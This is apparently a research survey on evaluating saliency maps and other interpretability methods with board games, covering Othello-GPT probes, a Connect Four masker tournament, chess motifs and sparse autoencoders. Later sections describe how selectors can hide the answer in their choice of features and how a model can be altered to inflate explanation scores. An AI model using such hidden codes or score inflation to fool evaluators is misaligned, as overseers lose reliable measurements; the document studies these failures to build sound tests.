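In Othello, saliency maps can be scored without expert judgment if the network's task is to name a legal move rather than a good one. A legal move has to trap opposing discs, so the rules determine exactly which discs make it legal.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, a network of the kind used for language, to continue lists of Othello moves without giving it the board or the rules. After training on 20 million random games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. The rate was 5.17% for a second version trained on about 110,000 championship games.

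A saliency map over the input would score earlier moves, and those scores are hard to interpret because each move can flip discs all over the board. Li and colleagues instead made saliency maps of the board state represented inside the network. They trained probes, small classifiers that predict the state of each square from the network's internal activations. At the best layer, the probe misclassified about 1.7% of squares. They then adjusted the activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, and let the network finish its computation.

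If the network uses this internal board, its predictions should now fit the altered position. In 1,000 test cases with reachable positions, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors (illegal moves included or legal ones missed), compared with 2.68 if the network had ignored the change. In another 1,000 cases with positions that no game can produce, the average was 0.06.

To explain a predicted move, Li and colleagues make a latent saliency map by changing each square in turn and recording how much the move's probability falls. In their example maps for the network trained on random games, the squares that make the move legal had high scores, and the other squares almost always had lower ones. They showed this with pictures and did not count how often the high-scoring squares were the ones that make the move legal, although the game's rules would have made this possible.

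The network trained on championship games had more diffuse maps. Squares that affect legality still tended to score highly, but so did many others. This makes sense because the network learned from experts, who choose moves for strategic reasons. The rules don't specify which squares are behind a strategic choice, so nobody can say whether the extra highlights are correct.

Changing one square at a time can also fail when it is clear which pieces decide the move. If an Othello move traps discs in two directions, it stays legal when only one of them is blocked, so all the squares involved could get low scores. The same thing happens in Connect Four when a move completes two lines.

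In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) looked for ground truth about the model in its individual neurons. For each neuron, they fitted a small decision tree that predicts its activity from the board. Each tree translates into a rule such as "this square is empty, the next one on the diagonal is the opponent's, and the one after that is mine". In the sixth of the network's eight layers, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

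To check the rules, Singh and colleagues switched off the neurons that should detect one way of making a move legal. They compared boards where the move was legal in that way with boards where it was legal in a different way. For squares outside the central four-by-four area, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34.4% of cases where the move was legal in that way and 7.9% of cases where it was legal in a different way. The neurons evidently help detect legal moves as their rules describe, but in most cases the network could still find the move without them, so the rules are an incomplete answer key. Singh and colleagues released a tool that lists the neurons for a given rule, so other researchers can test whether their methods find them.

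### Testing other kinds of explanation

Board games are also useful for testing explanations other than saliency maps. Dictionary learning breaks a network's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. It has the same evaluation problem as saliency methods, because nobody has a list of the features a language model uses.

Karvonen and colleagues avoided this problem with their Othello and chess networks by writing the list themselves. It contains 768 simple facts about the board for chess, such as "there is a white knight on f3", and 128 for Othello. They trained sparse autoencoders, the usual tool for dictionary learning, and scored them in two ways. Coverage measures how well the best feature for each fact detects it, averaged over all the facts. Board reconstruction selects features that are right at least 95% of the time when they signal a fact, then measures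 how well they together recover whole boards from new games. Both scores range from 0 to 1.

| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The untrained network gives a chance level, which is far from zero for coverage in Othello. The probes were trained on labelled boards and show how much of the information can be found. The autoencoders recovered most of the board but often lacked a separate feature for each fact. This can happen if a feature detects a common arrangement of several pieces. Such a feature is reliable when active, but it misses many boards that have one of those pieces in the same place.

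Autoencoders with 8,192 features also did better on these scores than those with 4,096, although the two sizes were equal on older measures. The main weakness of the scores is that the researchers choose the list of facts. If a network represents something that is not on the list, a feature that captures it does not raise the score.

Lin and colleagues started instead from features in Leela Chess Zero that looked interpretable and wrote a rule for each. A feature for opposing knights matched its rule perfectly. A feature for squares where the opposing queen threatens checkmate matched its rule 67% of the time when active, but was active in only 10% of the cases that fit the rule. They attribute such low figures to one concept being split among several narrower features. Because they chose features that already looked interpretable, the results are weak evidence about the rest of the network.

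Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, score explanations given in words. Each explanation has to name a motif, such as a dangerous passed pawn, and express it as a short program that returns true or false for any board. They test whether the motif separates favourable positions from unfavourable ones, and do not claim that a good motif reproduces the engine's internal reasoning.

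For each of 100 chess positions, Stockfish generates continuations after its best move and after a weaker one. A language model sees four boards from each group and proposes motifs. The test then uses 24 new boards:

- eight that follow the best move and keep the advantage, where the motif should be true
- eight that follow the weaker move, where it should be false
- eight "nearby negatives" that also begin with the best move but lose the advantage through a later mistake, where it should be false too

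The score is the lowest of the three accuracies. Nearby negatives expose motifs that describe parts of the position that don't decide the move. For example, "Black has a pawn on d6" may separate the first two groups perfectly, but it is still true on the nearby negatives, so its accuracy there is zero and so is its score. The Connect Four board that contained the red row without the blue one served the same purpose.

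Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored an average of 0.031 when asked directly for motifs. With BinProp, which first lists motifs more common in winning than in losing positions, it scored 0.296, the best result of the eight models tested. In Go, BinProp raised its score from 0.159 to 0.314.

A program that answered true or false at random for each board would be right about half the time in each group of eight, and the lowest of its three accuracies would average 0.35, which is higher than any of the chess averages. A real motif tends to give the same answer on similar boards, so when it fails, it often fails on a whole group and scores zero. The low averages therefore don't mean that the motifs are worse than useless, but they are hard to interpret without a baseline that fails in the same way.

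Press and Golubev also found that sets of motifs with higher scores were better at predicting which of two continuations Stockfish preferred, with a correlation of 0.66. In a second check, they asked fifteen titled chess players to choose between pairs of explanations. The players preferred the higher-scoring one in 60.8% of 232 choices (95% confidence interval 49.8% to 71.5%), and in 77.5% on questions where all the players agreed. Two players who judged the same pair agreed only 63% of the time, so expert opinion is a noisy reference for the quality of an explanation.

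## Scoring saliency maps by letting them play each other

The deciding pieces can serve as a reference only for moves that win immediately, and most moves in Connect Four do not. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore also score each saliency method by letting it choose which colours are shown to PI-50, the player trained with up to half of the colours hidden, and measuring how well PI-50 plays. This test covers every move of a game, including openings and blocks.

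### One turn of the tournament

Two teams play an ordinary game. Each team has a masker, which sees the whole board and uses one saliency method, and a player, which sees only the colours that its masker reveals. Both players are copies of PI-50, so the teams differ only in their maskers. A turn has five steps:

1. The masker gives PI-50 the whole board and notes the most probable move.
2. It computes a saliency map for the probability of that move.
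3. For each piece, it adds up the absolute values of the scores in the red grid and the blue grid. It ignores empty squares and the grid of open squares.
4. It reveals the colours of the highest-scoring half of the pieces, rounded up, and hides the rest.
5. PI-50 receives this partial board and draws a move at random from the probabilities it outputs.

The other team then does the same with its own method, and the teams alternate until the game ends.

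Each piece has two scores because it has an entry in both colour grids. A red piece is a 1 in the red grid and a 0 in the blue one. A gradient map also scores the 0, and this score measures how the output would change if some blue were added to the red piece's square. LRP-ε gives the 0 no relevance because a 0 adds nothing to the sums in the next layer, so only the score in the piece's own grid counts.

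In this position, red is to move after columns 6, 3, 3, 5, 5, 6, 7 and 4.

```
row 6   .  .  .  .  .  .  .
row 5   .  .  .  .  .  .  .
row 4   .  .  .  .  .  .  .
row 3   .  .  .  .  .  .  .
row 2   .  .  R  .  R  B  .
row 1   .  .  B  B  B  R  R
col     1  2  3  4  5  6  7
```

Blue threatens to complete the bottom row in column 2. Red has no winning move, so it has to play there first. Suppose PI-50 gives column 2 a probability of 0.94 when the whole board is visible. The masker may reveal four of the eight colours.

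A good map might rank the four blue pieces highest. The input to PI-50 then shows three blue pieces in a row with an open square beside them, and PI-50 will probably still block. A poor map might rank the three pieces in the second row and the blue piece in column 3 highest. This leaves the bottom pieces of columns 4 to 7 hidden, two red and two blue. Only one of the six arrangements with these counts has blue pieces in both column 4 and column 5. Playing column 4 looks attractive because it would give red three in a row on the second row. If PI-50 now gives column 4 a probability of 0.6 and column 2 only 0.15, it will usually leave the threat open, and blue will win on the next move.

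The probabilities are invented, but the situation has the same structure as the example from Wäldchen and colleagues in the first section, where PI-50 missed a block when given LRP's selection. A single position is weak evidence about LRP in general, since even a good method will sometimes hide a piece that matters.

### The results

Wäldchen and colleagues had seven saliency methods play each other in a round robin. As reference points, they added a masker that assigns random scores and one that reveals the whole board. Each pairing played 1,000 games, and a draw counted as half a win for each side. The table shows the win rates from the slides of their talk, in percent, for the method in each row against the opponent in each column.

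| | Full board | DeepSHAP | Guided Backprop. | Frank-Wolfe | Gradient | LRP-ε | DeepTaylor | SmoothGrad | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | 26.3 | – | 49.8 | 49.9 | 57.3 | 60.9 | 56.7 | 74.2 | 87.1 |
| Guided Backprop. | 25.4 | 50.2 | – | 49.6 | 57.9 | 61.6 | 61.6 | 76.5 | 86.1 |
| Frank-Wolfe | 29.4 | 50.1 | 50.3 | – | 58.7 | 60.4 | 58.6 | 74.2 | 84.8 |
| Gradient | 21.7 | 42.7 | 42.1 | 41.3 | – | 51.2 | 50.2 | 68.6 | 81.9 |
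| LRP-ε | 16.7 | 39.2 | 38.5 | 39.7 | 48.7 | – | 47.2 | 67.7 | 81.0 |
| DeepTaylor | 22.6 | 43.3 | 38.4 | 41.4 | 49.7 | 52.8 | – | 68.1 | 80.5 |
| SmoothGrad | 11.3 | 25.9 | 23.5 | 25.8 | 31.4 | 32.3 | 31.9 | – | 67.6 |

DeepSHAP, Guided Backpropagation and the Frank-Wolfe search for small sufficient sets performed best. Gradient maps, LRP-ε and DeepTaylor formed a second group, and SmoothGrad came last, though all seven methods beat random scores. None did nearly as well as the full board, which beat random scores in 93.5% of games.

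Luck in individual games accounts for some of the differences. If p is the true win rate and N the number of games, the standard error of a measured win rate is

√(p(1 − p)/N)

With p = 0.5 and N = 1,000, this is 0.0158, or about 1.6 percentage points. Draws make it slightly smaller. The slides also list a standard deviation for each pairing, but not how Wäldchen and colleagues calculated it. For the six most even pairings it averages 1.7 points, which is consistent with this estimate.

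If two methods are equally good, their result will land more than 3.1 percentage points from 50% by chance about one time in 20. The seven methods form 21 pairings, so about one such result is expected even if all the methods are equally good. A stricter threshold of 4.8 points keeps the chance of any false alarm across the 21 pairings at about 5%.

Each of the three leading methods beat each of the three in the second group by more than this threshold. The narrowest result was DeepSHAP's 56.7% against DeepTaylor. SmoothGrad lost by far more than the threshold. But within the leading group, no result was more than 0.4 points from even, and within the second group the largest gap was 2.8 points. The results therefore separate the methods into three groups but don't rank them within the first two. Detecting a true win rate of 51% with reasonable confidence would take about 10,000 games.

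More games would not show whether the ranking holds for other networks, since another copy of PI-50 might respond better to a different method's selections.

SmoothGrad lost to the plain gradient in more than two thirds of their games, so averaging over noisy copies of the board made the gradient map worse. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest this is because the noisy copies are not valid boards. They also used the settings recommended in two software libraries, which may have contributed, because an amount of noise that suits photographs may be too much for grids of zeros and ones. The result is evidence against SmoothGrad as people usually run it, but a version tuned for board games might do better.

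### Choices that affect the score

Anyone who repeats the tournament has to decide how many colours to reveal. Wäldchen and colleagues revealed half because PI-50 had trained with up to half hidden. When the number of pieces is even, revealing half goes slightly beyond that training, as partial Shapley values at 50% do. Revealing one more colour would fix this, but revealing many more would make the test less sensitive, because even a poor map would then hide few useful pieces.

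The choice between absolute and signed scores is less obvious. Suppose the gradient for the blue piece in column 4 of the example is 0.35 in the blue grid and −0.20 in the red grid. More blue on that square would make the block more probable, and more red would make it less probable. Both gradients are evidence that the piece being blue matters. Their absolute values add up to 0.55, but their signed sum is only 0.15. A better signed score subtracts the other colour's gradient from the gradient for the piece's own colour, which again gives 0.55.

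Even this signed score would treat some pieces differently from an absolute score. The red piece in column 3 makes column 4 more attractive, so it may get a negative score for the block. The masker may reveal this piece under absolute scores because its effect is strong, but would hide it under signed scores, making it easier for the player to repeat its original move. Signed scores therefore suit a test of whether the player repeats its move. Absolute scores seem fairer for testing whether it makes a good decision, because they can reveal evidence for and against the move. The choice makes no difference to DeepTaylor, whose scores are never negative.

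The player could also always choose its most probable move instead of drawing one at random. It would then blunder less often, but most of the methods always produce the same map for the same board, so two such teams would repeat the same game whenever the same team starts. A thousand games would then include at most two different ones. Drawing moves at random avoids this and also rewards a map for raising the probability of a good move from 0.6 to 0.9. The drawback is that PI-50 sometimes plays a move to which it assigns a low probability. A reasonable alternative would be to start each game from a different random opening and then always play the most probable move.

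Drawing moves at random also produces illegal moves. If PI-50 gives full columns a total probability of 0.5% on each of its last ten moves, it will play an illegal move in about 5% of games. Wäldchen and colleagues report rates between 0% and 6%, depending on the pairing. Guided Backpropagation's player apparently made an illegal move in 5% of its games against DeepSHAP, whose player did so in 2%. If these games counted as losses, leaving them out would raise Guided Backpropagation's score from 50.2% to 51.8%. This difference is about one standard error, so the way illegal moves are handled can't explain the gaps between the groups, but it can reverse the order within a group. The simplest solution is to set the probability of full columns to zero before drawing a move. In Connect Four, this doesn't reveal the colour of any piece.

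The first player has an advantage in Connect Four, so teams should take turns starting. Wäldchen and colleagues do not report who started. The almost even results among the three leading methods suggest that neither side in those pairings always had the advantage.

### Hiding more and more colours

A tournament at a single share of revealed colours could favour a method that happens to do well at that share, so Wäldchen and colleagues also draw an information-performance curve for each method. They hide a growing share of the colours, starting with the lowest-scoring ones, and measure how often PI-50 beats a copy of itself that sees the whole board. With nothing hidden, the two players are identical and should each win about half of the games. The win rate should fall more slowly for better maps.

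The curves run from 0% to 50% hidden and rank the methods much as the tournament does. This agreement is weak confirmation, because at 50% hidden the curve measures the same match as the tournament's full-board column. The win rates in that column show roughly where the curves end, from 29.4% for Frank-Wolfe down to 6.5% for random scores.

LRP-ε did worse than the gradient and DeepTaylor against their shared opponent, the full board, although its direct matches against both were close to even. It won 16.7% of its games against the full board, compared with 21.7% for the gradient and 22.6% for DeepTaylor. The standard error of these gaps is about 1.8 points, so LRP-ε is probably the weakest of the three.

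Each part of a curve tests a different part of the ranking. On a board with 20 pieces, hiding 10% of the colours affects only the two lowest-ranked pieces, so the start of the curve shows whether a map wrongly puts useful pieces at the bottom. The end shows whether it puts the useful pieces in the top half. No point on the curve depends on the order within the top half, since PI-50 always receives those colours. Testing that order would require hiding more than half the colours, and PI-50 did not train on such boards.

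### Why the two rankings differ

The deciding-pieces test from the previous section ranks the methods differently. DeepSHAP and Guided Backpropagation did well on both tests. Gradient maps and LRP-ε also found the deciding pieces far more often than Shapley sampling did, but they were only in the second group of the tournament. Frank-Wolfe shared first place in the tournament and found fewer deciding pieces than Shapley sampling. (Shapley sampling did not play in the round robin, probably because of its cost.)

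Wäldchen and colleagues do not explain why the gradient and LRP-ε dropped back, but one likely reason is that the tests use different positions. The deciding-pieces test uses only boards on which PI-50 assigns at least 90% probability to a winning move. In a tournament game, at most one move completes a line, and the others are openings, blocks and preparations. A method can therefore explain winning moves very well and still be mediocre at explaining most of the moves in a game.

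The tests also use different parts of the ranking, since the deciding-pieces test counts hits among the top three pieces, while the tournament depends on the whole top half. On a 20-piece board, a map that ranks the deciding pieces eighth, ninth and tenth gets no hits but still leaves the complete line visible to PI-50. A method that ranks them in the top three gets three hits even if it orders the other pieces badly. In a quieter position, where the player has to keep track of several possible lines for both sides, that method might hide pieces the player needs.

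The gradient has another disadvantage in the tournament because it describes how the output responds to tiny changes on the full board, while the masker hides half of the colours at once. If either of two groups of pieces is enough for PI-50 to find a move, a small change to one group hardly affects the output while the other is visible. Both groups may therefore get low scores, and the masker may then hide both.

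The two tests also differ in that, in Beechey and colleagues' terms, the deciding-pieces test is about behaviour, while the tournament measures outcomes. If PI-50's intended move is a mistake, a map that reveals exactly the colours that determined it will lead the player to repeat the mistake. A less accurate map might lead the player to a better move and so score higher.

It would be fairly easy to find out which of these explanations matters most by running a solver over the recorded games and counting, for each method, how often the player missed an immediate win and how often it missed a necessary block. If gradient maps rarely led to missed wins but often to missed blocks, the difference in positions would be the main cause.

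### When a method optimises the test

Frank-Wolfe's high rank in the tournament has to be interpreted separately because its objective resembles the test. Zhou and Shah (2022) point out in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* that many measures of explanation quality are solvable, meaning that a program can search directly for the explanation with the best score. For example, one measure compares the score a method gives each feature with how much the output changes when that feature alone is removed. A method that uses those changes as its scores gets a perfect result by definition.

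Zhou and Shah tried this with a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They combined two common measures. Comprehensiveness is the average fall in the network's output during a deletion test, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the average gap that remains during an insertion test, so lower is better. Their search builds a ranking from the top down and keeps the 100 best partial rankings at each step. Comprehensiveness minus sufficiency was 0.720 for the search, 0.649 for LIME, 0.218 for gradient maps and 0.006 for random scores. The search took 4.4 seconds per explanation, slightly less than LIME.

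This raises the concern of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. Zhou and Shah found little sign of this in their experiments. The search also did well on most other measures and was competitive on tests with planted answers. For these tests, they retrained the network on texts where only certain inserted or replaced words predicted the label. The search found 92% of the planted words when they had added a sentence to the texts of one class only, the best result of any method, but 60% when they had replaced words in both classes, compared with 65% for SHAP. Gradient maps followed the same pattern as in Connect Four, with decent results on most planted answers and poor ones on most measures based on removing words. Zhou and Shah attribute this to the two kinds of test measuring different things.

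In the tournament, the masker has to choose half of the colours so that PI-50 plays well. Frank-Wolfe uses PI-50 itself to search for a limited set of colours that keeps the probability of its original move as close as possible to the value on the full board. None of the other methods in the tournament tries out partial boards in this way. Frank-Wolfe's shared first place is therefore weaker evidence that its maps are good explanations than the same result is for DeepSHAP or Guided Backpropagation. Its poor result on the deciding pieces supports this. A method can't search for the solution to that test in the same way, because it has no access to the correct answer, although someone could still cheat by building the rules of Connect Four into a method.

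Wäldchen and colleagues are a little too generous in considering it impressive that DeepSHAP and Guided Backpropagation kept up with a method that optimises directly for winning. That method, Frank-Wolfe, optimises for repeating the original move, which is not always a good one. Its score is also far below the best possible even for that aim. A selection that fully preserved PI-50's policy would win about half of its games against the full board, but Frank-Wolfe won 29.4%. The shortfall may arise because fractional masks that work well can fail once the masker rounds them to visible or hidden, or because often no half of the colours preserves the policy.

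On smaller boards, the win rate of an exhaustive search would show how much the current leading methods could improve. There are 924 ways to reveal six of 12 colours and 184,756 ways to reveal ten of 20, so a program could run PI-50 on every selection and keep the best one. The search would not set a standard for good explanations, because a selector can also influence a player by choosing which otherwise uninformative features to reveal. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes this for image classifiers.

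### No repetition so far

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the tournament or entered newer methods in it, so there are no tournament results for LIME, integrated gradients, SARFA or a second copy of PI-50.

Other studies of saliency maps in games use different tests. *Check Mate* (2022) provides 30 million chess positions with approximate reference explanations that researchers can compare with a method's maps. *Evaluating Interpretability Methods for DNNs in Game Playing Agents* applies several saliency methods to a network that evaluates positions in Breakthrough and examines what they show about each piece's importance. Beechey and Şimşek test their fast estimates of Shapley values against exact values, which measures the accuracy of the calculation but not whether the scores help anyone play.

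*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which comes closest to comparing the same methods, checks whether gradient, SmoothGrad, LRP and perturbation maps lead to the same conclusions about 50 agents trained on variants of a video game. All the maps agreed on which of two balls the agents attended to more in each variant. The LRP maps put less weight on the agent's displayed score than the others did, possibly because the others are less sharp and spread onto the display when the agent moves close to it. Such agreement is reassuring for broad conclusions, but it doesn't show which map is right when they differ. In the tournament, LRP-ε beat SmoothGrad in 67.7% of games, so methods that agree on broad patterns can still differ greatly in which individual pieces they select.

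## Checking that the score measures the saliency method

A high win rate in the tournament shows that PI-50 plays well with the colours a method reveals, but the method may not have found the pieces that mattered. The masker has access to the whole board and to the move PI-50 would make on it, so its choice of pieces could help PI-50 in some other way. PI-50 may also respond oddly to some methods' masks, and the ranking may hold only for this game and this network.

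### A message in the choice of pieces

On a board with 20 pieces, a masker can choose which ten pieces' colours to reveal in 184,756 ways. This choice can carry about 17.5 bits (log₂ 184,756), while naming one of seven columns takes only about 2.8 bits (log₂ 7). If the masker and the player shared a code, the masker could communicate the move through its choice of pieces, regardless of their colours. Three agreed pieces would be enough, since hiding or revealing each one gives eight possible signals for seven columns. The saliency map would then highlight arbitrary pieces and still get an excellent score.

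*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) describes how such a code can arise unplanned when two networks train together. A selector picks a few features of each input, and a predictor must identify the label from those features alone. Training rewards both for correct predictions and usually penalises the selector for each feature it reveals. The selector receives the whole input, so it can work out the label itself. If it happens to reveal a certain pixel slightly more often for sevens than for other digits, the predictor can learn to answer "seven" when that pixel is visible. This rewards the selector for revealing the pixel more consistently for sevens, so its choice of pixels comes to encode the label.

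Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as labels, the best strategy for a selector and predictor reveals at most one feature. L2X, a method of this kind, came close to this on handwritten digits. Its selector revealed one of 784 pixels, and its predictor named the digit correctly 96.0% of the time. The choice of pixel can carry 9.6 bits, which is more than the 3.3 bits needed to encode the digit.

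The same mechanism can hide a feature that determines which other features matter. In one of their artificial datasets, the sign of x₁₁ decides whether the label depends on x₁ and x₂ or on x₃ to x₆. The selector can read x₁₁ and reveal only the relevant group. The predictor can then infer the rule from the revealed group, so it doesn't need x₁₁. L2X revealed x₁₁ in only 24% of cases, although x₁₁ mattered in all of them.

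*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) defines encoding through conditional dependence. Roughly, an explanation encodes the answer if knowing which features it selected helps predict the answer even when one already knows their values.

### EVAL-X and REAL-X

Jethani and colleagues detect codes with EVAL-X, which trains a separate predictor on inputs with each feature hidden at random with probability 1/2. These masks don't depend on the input, so they contain no code for the predictor to learn. The evaluator then gives the predictor the features that the selector chose. ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test described earlier, can't detect codes this way because its retrained network can learn them.

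REAL-X is a selection method based on the same idea. Its predictor learns only from random masks, and its selector then learns to choose features that help this predictor. BASE-X, a version of REAL-X used for comparison, and INVASE, an older method, both train the selector and predictor jointly. The table shows the accuracy of all three methods on the digits, where guessing would give about 10%.

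| Method | With its own predictor | With EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |

The exact figure for L2X means little, because the EVAL-X predictor practically never trained on images with only one visible pixel, so its predictions for such images are unreliable. During training, each of the 784 pixels was hidden with probability 1/2, which left about 392 visible, with a standard deviation of 14. The conclusion still holds, since the brightness of one pixel can't identify a digit 96% of the time.

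A more serious weakness of EVAL-X is that it gives optimal scores to two simple schemes for encoding the label, as *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) shows. Random masks prevent the predictor from learning a new code, but the predictor still associates some features with some labels. A long film review usually contains both favourable and unfavourable words, so a selector that has already predicted a label can often pick a word that leads the predictor to the same label.

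### How far this protects PI-50

PI-50 also trained on random masks, without any of the saliency methods, so it can't have learned a code from those methods. But a masker may still find selections that happen to make PI-50 respond with the intended move, even though the selection doesn't justify it. Frank-Wolfe is most at risk because it searches for selections that preserve the move.

A simple control would be to train a second copy of PI-50 from a different random seed. The masker would compute its maps from the first copy, and the second copy would play. Colours that reveal a real threat should help both copies, while a selection that exploits a quirk of the first should lose its advantage. A method is therefore suspect if its score drops much more than the others' when the second copy plays. This control should supplement the original test rather than replace it, because the second copy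 may not use the same features as the first. Hase and colleagues raise the same objection to EVAL-X.

One could test for a message directly by keeping the same pieces visible but shuffling their colours. If the player still chooses the intended column more often than it does with random masks and shuffled colours, the pattern of visible pieces must carry information. PI-50 should not show this effect, but a player trained together with its masker might.

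Hsia and colleagues also show that changing the model, here the player, can inflate the score. They gave a text classifier an extra program that detects whether an input is a complete text, only the highlighted words, or the text without them. The program leaves the classifier's answer unchanged for complete texts and otherwise returns whatever confidence gives the best score. For film reviews, this raised the sum of the two standard measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, from −0.05 to 0.77 for randomly highlighted words, out of a maximum of 1. A Connect Four player could recognise partly hidden boards just as easily, so a random masker is a useful control for the player as well as for the methods. In the tournament, the random masker lost clearly to all seven methods, which shows that results with PI-50 depend on what is selected.

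### Evidence for only one move

The masker explains only the move that PI-50 rates highest. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) shows that an explanation of one chosen answer can make that answer look more probable than it is, even to an ideal predictor. In one of the paper's invented examples, a hospital note says that a patient "denies chest pain", and leaving out "denies" makes readmission look 80% likely instead of 55%.

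Suppose PI-50 gives column 4 a probability of 0.45 on the full board and column 2, which blocks a threat, 0.40. One selection of colours hides the threat and changes these probabilities to 0.80 and 0.05. Another changes them to 0.40 and 0.35. A method that considers only support for column 4 would choose the first selection. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath recommend methods that try to preserve the whole distribution, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the full and partial predictions. If the other five columns keep their relative probabilities, the divergence is 0.57 for the first selection and 0.03 for the second, so such a method would choose the second. The tournament's use of absolute scores offers some protection, because it means a masker can also reveal strong evidence against the move.

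The leak would be worse if the masker explained the solver's move instead of PI-50's. The masker could then pass on information that PI-50 doesn't have, and the player might do better with half of the colours than with all of them. Any method that won more than half of its games against the full board would therefore need further checking. The highest win rate was 29.4%, so there is no sign of a leak this strong.

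### Chosen masks and random masks

*A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) treats codes learned in joint training and artefacts of masked inputs as separate problems. Training on random masks solves the first but only partly solves the second, because saliency methods don't choose masks at random.

On a 20-piece board, PI-50 was trained with the colours of at least 11 pieces visible. When exactly 11 are chosen at random, they include a given set of three deciding pieces 14% of the time. A good saliency method would show all three on almost every board. Its masks may also tend to reveal neighbouring pieces or pieces of one colour. Any of these boards could occur in PI-50's training, but few like them did.

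Good average performance on random masks is therefore weak evidence about a particular method's masks. If PI-50 responded badly to one in 10,000 of the ways to reveal ten colours, its average performance on random masks would barely change. But there would still be about 18 such selections on the board, and a method might favour one of them.

Jethani and colleagues checked EVAL-X for this problem on their artificial data. With 11 features there are 2,048 possible subsets, so they trained a separate model for each subset and used these models to score the same selections. EVAL-X's scores, measured as area under the ROC curve, were up to 0.027 lower than the separate models' scores. REAL-X came first in both evaluations on all three datasets, but the two lowest methods swapped places on one dataset. There, L2X scored 0.742 and INVASE 0.740 under EVAL-X, while L2X scored 0.759 and INVASE 0.767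 under the separate models. Small differences between methods can therefore come from the evaluator.

Training a separate model for each subset of pieces isn't feasible for a 20-piece board, which has more than a million subsets. But the comparison suggested earlier, between copies of PI-50 trained with different seeds, would also help here. If the copies disagree more on a method's masks than on random masks of the same size, PI-50's response to the method's masks probably depends on its training seed.

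Another control would take the mask that a method chose for one board and apply this "borrowed" mask to another board with the same occupied squares but different colours. This would keep the shape of the mask and mostly remove its connection to what matters on the board. If PI-50 plays better with one method's borrowed masks than with another's, part of the difference between the methods is due to the shape of their masks. Comparing each method's original masks with its borrowed ones would correct for this.

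Fine-tuning PI-50 on the chosen masks would make them familiar to it, but PI-50 could then also learn any code the masks contain, as in ROAR.

### Calculations on boards that cannot exist

PI-50 always receives a real board with some colours hidden, but the saliency methods choose which colours to hide using calculations that depend on other inputs. Wäldchen and colleagues point out that this affects all three groups of saliency methods. Training doesn't directly control a network's gradient, so in principle the gradient could contain nothing useful. Gradient descent tends to make it informative, but someone can destroy this information after training. DeepSHAP and LRP compare the signals in every layer with baseline values, so they rely on artificial comparisons inside the network as well as at its input.

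The tournament is still fair, because a method whose calculation goes wrong makes worse selections and loses games, which is what the test should detect. But the loss is hard to explain. SmoothGrad may have done badly because averaging gradients is a poor idea in Connect Four, or only because its noise turns pieces into fractions of pieces. Testing a modified version of each method could separate the two explanations.

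| Method | Unrealistic step | Control |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | Adds random noise to the board | Average gradients over copies with random colours hidden |
| DeepSHAP | Compares the board with reference inputs | Use partly hidden copies of the same board as references |
| Gradient | Measures tiny changes in a piece | Hide each colour in turn and compare the ranking |
| Frank-Wolfe | Reveals fractions of a colour | Search by swapping whole colours in and out |

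The choice of reference board matters for DeepSHAP. An empty board, for example, differs from the actual board in which squares are occupied as well as in colour, so the scores mix the effect of a piece's colour with the effect of its presence. A copy of the actual board with some of the pieces' colours hidden differs only in colour. The copies should hide no more colours than were hidden during PI-50's training.

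The tournament also makes some kinds of manipulation harder. Suppose someone alters PI-50 so that its gradients highlight harmless pieces, while its play on full and partly hidden boards stays the same. The gradient masker would reveal those pieces, and its win rate would fall.

### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

The controls above test for specific faults. In later work on image and tabular data, Wäldchen and colleagues tried to guarantee that the selected features are informative, using an idea from interactive proofs. In their Merlin-Arthur classifier, a helpful selector called Merlin sends features that should lead to the right answer, while an adversarial selector called Morgana sends features from the same input that should lead to a wrong one. The classifier, Arthur, receives the features without their source and may answer "don't know".

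They illustrate this with pictures of boats and islands in which sea and sky are equally common in both classes. Without Morgana, Merlin can send the sea for every boat and the sky for every island, and Arthur will learn the code. But Morgana can send the sky from a picture of a boat, and Arthur will call the picture an island. To avoid such mistakes, Arthur has to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky. For a boat, Merlin then has to send something that appears only in pictures of boats, such as part of the boat.

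Two measurable quantities describe how well this works:

- Completeness is the probability that Arthur gives the right class when Merlin sends the features.
- Soundness is the probability that Arthur avoids the wrong class when Morgana sends them. "Don't know" counts as a success here.

The aim is to infer a feature's precision, which usually can't be measured. Precision is the probability that a random input containing the feature has the same class as the input Merlin took it from. With two equally common classes, a useless feature has a precision of 0.5.

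For a fixed Merlin strategy, ε is the share of inputs on which either Merlin fails to convince Arthur of the right class or Morgana tricks him into the wrong one. If Morgana plays as well as possible and Arthur minimises ε in response, then by the min-max theorem Merlin's features completely determine the class on a set containing at least a share 1 − ε of the inputs.

### One fish or many fruit

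The theorem says nothing about precision on the full dataset, which can be much lower. Wäldchen and colleagues show this with 14 pictures in two classes:

- "One fish or many fruit" has six pictures with a different fish each, and one picture with six different fruits.
- "One fruit or many fish" has six pictures with one of those fruits each, and one picture with all six fish.

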